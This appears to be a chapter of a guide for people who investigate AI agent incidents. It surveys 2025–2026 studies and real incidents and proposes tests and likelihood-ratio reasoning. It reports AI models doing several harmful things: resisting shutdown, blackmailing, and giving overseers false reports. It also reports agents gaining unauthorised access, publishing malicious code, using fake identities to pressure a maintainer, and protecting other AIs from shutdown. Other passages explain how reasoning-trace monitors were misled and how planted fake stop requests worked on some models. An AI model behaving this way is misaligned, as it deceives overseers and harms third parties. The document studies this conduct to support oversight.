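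Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, 96%, in a test where the researchers had put a threat to the model and a damaging secret in the same inbox. Few office agents will ever meet that combination, so 96% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4 would blackmail people who tried to replace it. The experiments showed that models could produce a coercive plan without anyone asking for one.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Opus 4's generation of models had received most of its safety training in ordinary chats without tools. Given the blackmail scenario, such a model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as fiction about AI often does. Two results support this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and training on new stories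 about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misbehaviour. However, an agent that sends a real threat because it is following a story would do just as much harm.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. This is real progress, but it doesn't prove that the underlying problem is gone, for two reasons.

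Models may recognise that they are being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the safety document that Anthropic published with Haiku 4.5. The model had often mentioned that it was probably in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

The other is that a developer can train a model on situations like those in the test. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. They warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. For later models, Anthropic turned to broader methods, such as training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

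### What newer models do instead

In 2026 experiments, Lynch and colleagues found a subtler failure in several newer Claude models. They asked the models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers varied what they told the judging model about how they would use its label.

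When told that "non-compliant" labels would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When told instead that a "compliant" label would count against the behaviour, it was wrong 16.7% of the time. The same change cut Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same each time, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the difference.

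In one case, Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant" but then returned the label "compliant". Such a label is a report to the overseer, and the reasoning showed that this one was false. The people collecting the labels could not have seen the disagreement unless they also read the reasoning.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%. In most of the remaining attempts it gave no valid label, usually because it openly refused, which Anthropic's constitution permits. But when the researchers restored the looser definition and offered "decline to label" as an official answer, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of attempts.

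Models from other developers mislabelled much less often, at 1.1% to 14.4% under the original instructions. The comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers chose transcripts about topics that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. The experiment is useful to an assessor mainly because it found false reports in models that no longer blackmail anyone.

### "NOT okay", and then it went ahead

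In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic checked whether its own models had reached real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet.

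In one run, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package to solve its exercise. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that its surroundings were staged, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and published the package. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

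Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let the task continue.

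Some of the evidence for this comes from showing other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described its evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. The gap somewhat overstates the bias, because Mythos 5 had also been told there was no internet access, which counts as evidence.

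A second experiment is more persuasive. Anthropic went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs.

Mythos 5's beliefs did affect its behavior. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to publish the package by that route. It also stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An assessor who finds such a reminder in the log should therefore check how much work the agent had done since reading it.

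### Invented identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered another case on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent running on Mythos 5 that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project while working on a security challenge. The project's human maintainer had to approve any change. The agent created several false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

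The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

The maintainer had authority over the project, not the agent, so strictly speaking wasn't its overseer. But the agent manipulated an approval step, and many companies rely on the same kind of step to control their own agents. In the accounts office, the equivalent would be an agent that poses as three satisfied suppliers to persuade the bookkeeper to release a payment.

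This is worse than the incidents in Anthropic's own tests, where Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. In AISI's test, the agent changed the record that other people were using to judge it, so its public account of itself was neither true nor complete.

AISI's set-up explains part of the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told it not to deceive people or use the internet this way. But the agent behaved similarly in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI couldn't be certain when, or to what extent, the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

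### From tests to deployed systems

Both cases show that a current model can do these things without anyone telling it to, but they are poor evidence of how often a deployed model will do them. Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in about one Mythos 5 run in five. The reviews covered different tasks and mixes of models, and a gap that wide suggests the rate depends heavily on the situation.

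The testers had also removed protections that ordinary customers' systems have. Anthropic estimates that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents in its July report, and that the filter in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

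An agent outside a test has also pressured someone who turned it down. Lynch and colleagues cite the case of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One case can't show how often this happens, and an assessor would want to see what instructions the agent's owner had given it.

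### Why reasoning traces mislead in both directions

A trace can make harmful behaviour look innocent. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads traces for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well.

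Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, one tool detected a signal that the surroundings were real. This hints at doubts the model never wrote down. Anthropic calls the evidence weak because the tool's explanations can be made up. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was aware of being misleading.

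A trace can also make behaviour look more deliberate than it was. In another of the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and attacked it anyway. The model also assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise, which someone reading that statement alone would miss. When Anthropic replayed the run with further evidence that the company was real, Opus 4.7 acted against it about as often as before. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. A direct instruction not to proceed reduced the rate to zero.

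Opus 4.7 was still reckless, because it hardly ever checked whether it had permission. But a model that assumes permission too readily needs a different remedy from one that ignores a refusal, and an assessor couldn't tell from the alarming sentence in the trace which kind of model it was.

Training can make reasoning traces less reliable. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to produce such reasoning whether or not its behaviour improves. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot".

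Traces are still worth using. Anthropic still trusts traces and follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them than interpreting results from the newer methods. A trace is especially useful when an assessor can check something in it. Gemini's plan to intervene secretly is much stronger evidence because the altered run matched it.

### What a confession is worth

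After an incident, people ask the agent why it acted as it did. The agent produces its answer in response to the question and may have no better access to the cause than the person asking, even if the answer is detailed and apologetic.

Anthropic interrupted recordings of the incidents at various points and questioned the models. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 first claimed that it had authority to access the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted this authority and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it didn't. The concession was correct, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 knew this when it acted. The second question may have made it consider permission for the first time.

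Mythos 5 was more likely to change what it said than what it did. Sometimes it admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. It acknowledged harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise.

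The best reason to discount confessions is that two models confessed to bias in actions they hadn't taken. Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 transcripts of what the older models had done, presented as their own actions, and asked whether the reasoning was biased. They admitted bias in nearly every case. They couldn't have been recalling their motives, so they were judging the transcripts as an outsider would.

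A confession like the one Summer Yue got from her agent is therefore more like a comment on the conversation than testimony. Denials call for the same caution. An assessor should ask several neutral questions before any pointed ones, record the exact wording, and use the answers as leads. Gemini's admission was useful because it named a change that the project lead could look for. Its statement that it "actively hid my actions to avoid detection" adds little to what the omission and the earlier trace had already shown, though it sounds more revealing.

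An agent also shouldn't get much credit for honesty if it confessed only after the overseer had the evidence. By then the notice has failed the fourth test.

### The case against "rogue"

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* is one of many headlines that described the summer's incidents as AI going rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that attracts clicks and obscures the important issues. In it, Glyn Moody describes the incidents at length, including the false identities in AISI's test, and doesn't treat them as minor.

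Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, an article in Fortune, is more concerned about who benefits from the word "rogue". If the public thinks that AI agents act on their own, the companies that build them look less responsible. He quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who calls it "accountability laundering" when designers, deployers and customers can each say that somebody else is responsible. He also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

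The critics are right that people bear responsibility. People connected Anthropic's models to the internet by mistake, and people at AISI gave an agent open access without monitoring designed to watch it in real time. A report that describes only a rogue agent would omit these decisions.

Seth's remark is less convincing. People set the agents' goal, to solve a security exercise, but they didn't choose the methods. Nobody at AISI told an agent to invent supporters for its code. Similarly, a company that tells a salesman to increase sales hasn't told him to forge a customer's signature, though it may well be liable if he does.

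An assessor can also judge the behaviour without settling what, if anything, the AI wanted. The newsletter One Useful Thing argues that these incidents show an agent can pursue a goal, change its plan when it meets resistance and involve real people without anyone asking it to, but don't show that AI is conscious or has desires like ours. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, takes a similar approach. It lists indicators, which are behaviours such as deception that would be worrying if observed, and looks for indications, which are documented evidence that those behaviours have occurred. It classes AISI's case as deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

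Even "deception" can suggest an intention, so the assessor should describe the act first. In AISI's case, the assessor might record that the agent created accounts under invented names, used them to press for approval of its code, and edited its earlier activity after someone objected. The notes should also include that AISI had given the agent internet access and hadn't forbidden it to contact people. Readers can then understand what happened without having to decide whether the agent was rogue.

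## Test the rival explanations

Suppose the bookkeeper tells the invoice agent to stop, and it keeps paying even though the logs show that it received her message. The logs establish that she couldn't overrule it, but they may not show why. An assessor can learn more by putting a copy of the agent through the same situation many times, changing something in each round, and counting how often it still keeps paying.

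The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the investigation of such incidents "model forensics". It distinguishes misalignment, where an AI knowingly violated its user's intent, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If an agent deleted the code that monitors it because it was trying to speed up the software, a filter that holds destructive commands for approval should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape the monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter. The essay describes ten kinds of alarming behaviour for which researchers later found a more benign explanation. The examples were chosen to make that point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, but they are a good reason not to infer a motive from a single act.

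### Six explanations

An agent might ignore a stop command for any of these reasons:

- **Unclear instructions.** Someone told it to pay every invoice by five o'clock and also to stop when asked, without ranking the two.
- **A lost instruction.** The rule about stopping dropped out of the text the model could see, as Summer Yue suspected had happened to her instruction to wait.
- **Eagerness to finish.** It understood the command but gave more weight to completing its task.
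- **Belief that the setting is a test.** It thought that nobody's money was at stake, or that getting past the command was the point of the exercise.
- **Imitation of stories.** The situation resembled fiction about AI in its training text, and it continued the plot.
- **A standing tendency to avoid correction.** It would resist being stopped or changed in many settings, whatever its task.

The explanations predict different changes in the rate of ignored commands when the assessor alters the situation, for example by raising the stakes so that the agent faces permanent replacement instead of a pause.

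| Explanation | Clearer priority for stopping | No unfinished task | A different goal | Apparent monitoring | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Falls to about zero | Falls to about zero | Depends on whether the new goal conflicts with stopping | No change | No change |
| Lost instruction | Falls only if the agent reads the rule shortly before it acts | Falls, as there is nothing left to carry on with | No change | No change | No change |
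| Eagerness to finish | Falls, perhaps not to zero | Falls to about zero | Rises if the prompt stresses the goal more | Little change | Little change |
| Belief in a test | Depends on what the agent thinks the test is for | Hard to predict | Hard to predict | May rise or fall | May rise if the threat looks staged |
| Imitation of stories | Little change while the scene stays dramatic | Falls if the scene becomes dull | Little change in the same scene | Depends on the story | Rises |
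| Standing tendency | May fall here and return elsewhere | Continues | Continues | Falls | Rises |

No single column is enough to identify the cause. If the agent ignores fewer commands when someone seems to be watching, it may be hiding a standing tendency to ignore them, or it may be behaving well because it thinks it is being tested. Several explanations can also be true of the same agent, so an assessor will usually rule out some and rank the rest.

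### The shutdown experiments of 2025

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes the most thorough use of this method so far, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, carried out for the research group Palisade. Each model had to solve a short series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut down the machine. It could let that happen and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and keep going.

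Several 2025 models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three he describes as the most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. He finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

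The clarifications are more informative. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interfered with the task left Grok 4's rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the message told Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

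In the table of explanations, a fall this steep fits either unclear instructions or eagerness to finish. Grok 4's results fit eagerness better, because it still resisted in two-thirds of runs after the researchers explicitly addressed the conflict between finishing and stopping. Only an instruction that overrode all others had much effect.

Schlatter and colleagues also put the instruction not to interfere in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Companies commonly put their most important rules there, but the models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in that position. In the worst case, a model interfered 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The paper's abstract calls the lower obedience surprising and doesn't explain it. A company whose only rule about stopping is in the system prompt should therefore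 test whether its agent follows it.

Thorstad argues that these experiments are weak evidence about catastrophe because the models did no significant harm by resisting, the researchers used only one task, and the problem was largely limited to one of 13 models. The first two points are fair. The third depends on where the researchers put the instruction. When it was in the system prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini also resisted in 23.4% of runs.

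### Confusion or determination?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that allowing the shutdown came before everything else, and explained how to comply. All three models stopped resisting, even when they were told that a newer model would replace them. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

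Together, those three columns of the table are strong evidence against a strong standing tendency toward self-preservation in these models. A model with that tendency should have resisted most when it faced deletion. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original instructions had not made clear which of two orders the models should follow.

A participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, independently repeated part of this work using Palisade's code, with 100 runs for each version of the instructions. The model o4-mini resisted in about 15% of runs with the original instructions and in none with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. The 15% is lower than Palisade's 23.4%, but a sample of 100 could produce a gap of that size by chance. The model might still resist at a low rate under the DeepMind-style instructions, but a rate of 15% would almost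 certainly have shown up in 100 runs, so the clarification clearly worked on o4-mini.

Palisade replied that it had attributed the resistance to unfinished tasks, as its paper's title indicates, and never to a survival drive. DeepMind's results support that explanation. Palisade added that its own version of the clarification hadn't eliminated resistance in every model. The difference may be due to wording, because DeepMind's version also told the models how to comply.

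Both sides agree that these models resisted mainly to complete their task, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. DeepMind's researchers see the resistance as an accident risk that better instructions can reduce. Their critics reply that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what Stuart Russell predicted when he said that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

The disagreement is about whether people can rank an agent's goals for it in advance. If a sentence in the prompt reliably makes the agent put stopping first, a company can fix the problem by adding that sentence. But someone has to foresee each conflict, and a rule about shutdown may not cover other ways of avoiding correction. In the bookkeeper's case, the critics have the better argument about risk, though DeepMind is more convincing about what to try first.

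### Protecting another AI

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026), describes a 2026 study in which researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would prevent the shutdown of a different AI. At a fictional company, one model had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down.

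All seven models tested sometimes protected the other AI. They inflated its scores, copied it to another server or disabled the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that shutting the other model down would be unethical. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

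Eagerness to finish the task does not easily explain these results. An agent that cared only about completing its task would have graded the work accurately and let the shutdown go ahead. Some models also graded honestly when they thought people were watching and cheated when they thought nobody was, as expected from a standing tendency (see the table).

Imitation is still a serious possibility. The models read documents about their relationship with a fellow AI that was about to be switched off, and many fictional stories start that way. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that her team doesn't know the cause. The possible explanations in the paper include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models.

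Google DeepMind published work in March 2026 that points the other way. According to Kahn, its researchers found that earlier cases of models scheming to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and businesses' prompts almost never included it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a similar result from Hopman and colleagues. When they removed an instruction telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the model's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Removing that one sentence greatly reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

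Song says her prompts contained no language stressing the goal. If so, removing such language isn't enough to make a model safe in every situation. Both findings can be right, because a prompt that stresses the goal may lead a model to protect itself, while a story about a colleague may lead it to protect someone else.

Later DeepMind studies looked at how often Gemini misbehaves in more ordinary work. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to scheme. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to act as independent agents or gave them a hidden goal. *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini in 17 simulated jobs that gave it an incentive to sabotage, and it misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. *Gram* attributes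 many of these cases to "overeagerness", a mixture of pursuing the goal too hard and getting carried away with a role.

The Berkeley team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the other model's files even in agent software that companies use. The team kept its invented scenario, however, so this finding need not contradict Krakovna and colleagues' result. Krakovna and colleagues used real code and real surroundings, which makes their result the better guide to ordinary work at Google, although Google was testing its own models. An assessor whose agent supervises other agents should take the Berkeley result more seriously, because grading another AI is then part of the agent's job.

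### Same facts, opposite role

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a standing tendency toward self-preservation. They gave a model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether a company should switch to the slightly better one. In one version the model played the system already in use, and in the other it played the proposed replacement. Only the model's role changed between versions, so a consistent adviser should give the same answer in both.

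The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing it, but recommended switching when playing the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. They often cited the cost or risk of switching when playing the old system, but dismissed the same concerns when playing the new one. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which made either answer easy to defend.

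A high score alone doesn't establish bias, but chance can't explain this pattern. A model that answered at random would reverse itself in this direction in 25% of scenarios, but it would also argue against its own interest in another 25%, and the researchers say that this was extremely rare.

Role-playing could explain much of the reversal. A lawyer would also argue differently for the other side, and that wouldn't be evidence of self-preservation. The models only gave advice and did nothing to prevent their replacement. The tendency also varies too much between models to be inevitable: Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in 3.5% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 in 20.3% and its successor GPT-5.2 in 61.3%. Models generally reversed themselves less often when allowed to reason for longer. One small Qwen model did so in 85.6% of scenarios with reasoning switched off and 41.6% with it on.

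Swapping the roles is useful to an assessor because it tests whether a model wants to survive without asking it. The model's answer to a direct question would mostly reveal how its developer trained it to answer.

### The newest tests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in October. They took recordings of programming agents at work, interrupted them at some point with a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are standard sets of programming problems, and SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real developers. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, that made 63,000 tests.

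Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any of the three. These rates are far below Palisade's from 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable. Palisade counted models that interfered with a shutdown mechanism, while Biyani and colleagues counted any that postponed, refused or went on working.

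In these tests, the models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator. Biyani and colleagues had first run a smaller version of the tests without this check. They also hid 32 fake stop requests in files that each model had to read. The right response to these requests was to carry on.

| Model | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, with the check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
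|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The table suggests that an instruction may also be unclear because the agent does not know who is giving it. Taken together, the columns suggest that Fable 5 is careful about whom it obeys, though an assessor who saw only the middle column might think it tends to resist. Gemini 3.1 Pro is so easy to stop that anyone who can put text in front of it might be able to do so. The smaller version also lacked the reminder attached to each request in the main tests, so doubts about authority may not explain the whole difference.

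These explanations don't account for every failure in the main tests either. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had verified that the request was genuine, though these were less than 1% of all SWE-chat tests. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another, it was warned to stop because its budget was nearly used up, and it took the warning as a reason to work faster.

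If models fail because they are eager to finish, failures should be more common near the end of a task. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, the failure rate peaked around the middle and then fell, partly because models became less suspicious of the request. The same failure therefore had different causes in different settings, and perhaps in different models.

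Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only how an agent responds once a request arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score.

### When the model suspects a test

All of these results come from situations that researchers set up. A model that suspects this may behave unusually well, or it may misbehave because nothing seems to be at stake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognised which behaviour a test was looking for and engaged in it anyway. It also reports that Gemini often treats such situations as puzzles to solve by unconventional means.

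Researchers can compare runs in which a model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. In the sabotaged experiment from the previous section, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is far too small to support a conclusion from 20 runs, and a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

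*Why did my model do that*, a set of worked investigations, separates a model's awareness that its surroundings look artificial from its awareness of what the researchers are measuring. The second is more damaging, because a model can't easily adjust its behaviour to pass a test unless it has identified what the test is for.

More realistic tests help. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each recording was to be a test. The SWE-chat recordings scored 0.79 on average after the stop request, about the same as recordings of real use, at 0.81, while both sets of programming problems scored about 0.95 or higher. But the model under test may notice things that these outside judges miss. Even if an agent behaves well in every test, an assessor can't completely rule out that it would behave differently in a setting it was sure was real.

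### Causes that combine

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. In one investigation in *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. Kimi revealed this to the investors in 65% of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling details, the rate fell to 35%, and no other single change had nearly as large an effect. The rate reached about 3% only when they removed several causes together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other causes were gone.

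*Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found that phrases encouraging long-term thinking and independent action can have opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro in different prompts. An operator who deletes such a phrase because it caused problems in one published experiment could make their own agent worse.

An agent's behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, although both involve programming. Solving maths problems in a sandbox differs even more from paying suppliers, so the bookkeeper's employer can't rely on any published rate and has to test its own agent.

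### A minimal set of tests

The operator needs a copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions and tools, connected to a simulated bank. They also need the full message history from the incident and a snapshot of the files as they were at the time. Without these, they can only test something similar. These seven versions cover the main explanations:

| Version | What the operator changes | What to look for |
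|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | How often the agent ignores the stop command, for comparison with the other versions |
| 2 | States at the start that stopping comes before any payment | A large fall suggests unclear instructions, or eagerness that a firm rule can overcome |
| 3 | Repeats that statement just before the stop command | If this works and version 2 doesn't, the agent probably lost the earlier instruction |
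| 4 | Sends the command after the last payment, when the agent has only to shut down | If it still resists, eagerness to finish isn't the whole cause |
| 5 | Lets the agent confirm that the command came from the bookkeeper | A large fall suggests that it doubted who was asking |
| 6 | Tells the agent in half the runs that someone is watching, and in the other half that nobody is | A difference suggests that it adjusts to being observed, either to hide something or to pass a test |
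| 7 | Gives it a different job, and tells it that the shutdown is permanent | If it resists here too, a standing tendency becomes more likely |

Version 7 changes two things at once to save time. If the agent resists, the operator should test each change separately. To test whether the agent is imitating stories, the operator should also run a comparison that removes anything dramatic from the agent's files, such as emails about replacing it, and leaves the command unchanged.

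A hundred runs of each version are usually enough to distinguish a 30% rate from a 15% rate, but not from a 25% rate. A behavior that happens 3% of the time could also fail to appear in a hundred runs. The operator should try at least two wordings of each change, because small differences in wording had large effects in the shutdown studies.

If the agent still resists, the operator can check whether it tries to hide its resistance. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on the same methods, investigated why Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts in programming tasks. The model took fewer shortcuts when there was less work to avoid, which suggested that it was avoiding effort. The researchers then let it choose how widely someone would review its work. If it had known it was doing wrong, it would probably have picked a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, but it never did. The paper treats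 this as limited reassurance, since the model might have misunderstood the choice or suspected a test. The invoice agent's operator could similarly let it choose which payments the bookkeeper checks, and see whether it leaves out the ones it made after she told it to stop.

If the agent never ignores the command in version 1, the other versions can't explain the incident. The operator should then check that the copy received the same messages in the same order as the original, including any that the harness delayed.

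## How much the sign should change your mind

One agent pays an invoice before anyone has approved it. Another, after a bookkeeper tells it to stop, disables the cancel button and tells her that the button works. Both keep a person from overruling a decision, but an assessor should worry far more about the second agent.

How much a sign should change an assessor's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if a suspicion is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. A sign that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the assessor's opinion, however alarming it looks.

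### A worked example

Suppose an assessor is judging whether an invoice agent is subverting oversight or is just badly configured or mistaken. Before looking at the incident, the assessor thinks 1 agent in 100 is subverting oversight. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 agents, 100 are subverting oversight, and 60 of those act first because this is an easy way to avoid a veto. Another 1,980 agents, or 20% of the remaining 9,900, also act first because their owners set them up that way. The chance that an agent which acts first is subverting oversight is then 60 in 2,040, or about 3%.

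Now suppose that 30% of subverting agents and 0.3% of others would disable an override after a clear order to stop and then lie about it. That gives 30 subverting agents and about 30 others, so the chance that an agent in this group is subverting rises to about 50%. An agent with no tendency to avoid correction could also be in this group if it mistook the cancel button for a software fault, removed it, and later repeated an old status message that the button was working.

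There is a shorter way to do the same calculation:

*odds after the sign = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

A 1% suspicion is odds of 1 to 99. Acting first has a likelihood ratio of 3, which makes the odds 3 to 99, or about 3%. Disabling the override and lying has a likelihood ratio of 100, which makes the odds 100 to 99, or about 50%.

| Suspicion before the sign | After the agent acts first | After it disables an override and lies about it |
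|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1% | 3% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 92% |

Two assessors can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the agent because they began with different suspicions. It helps if assessors write down how likely they think loss of control is before reading the agent's reasoning trace, since it's easy to choose a starting figure afterwards that justifies the alarm.

The result also depends heavily on the 0.3%. If 3% of ordinary agents would disable an override and misreport it, the ratio would be 10 and the suspicion would rise only to about 9%. Testing the rival explanations helps estimate this figure. If a copy of the agent, given ordinary instructions, often mistakes the cancel button for a fault, the sign is much weaker evidence. The 30% is harder to estimate, because nobody has a large collection of agents known to be subverting oversight in real workplaces.

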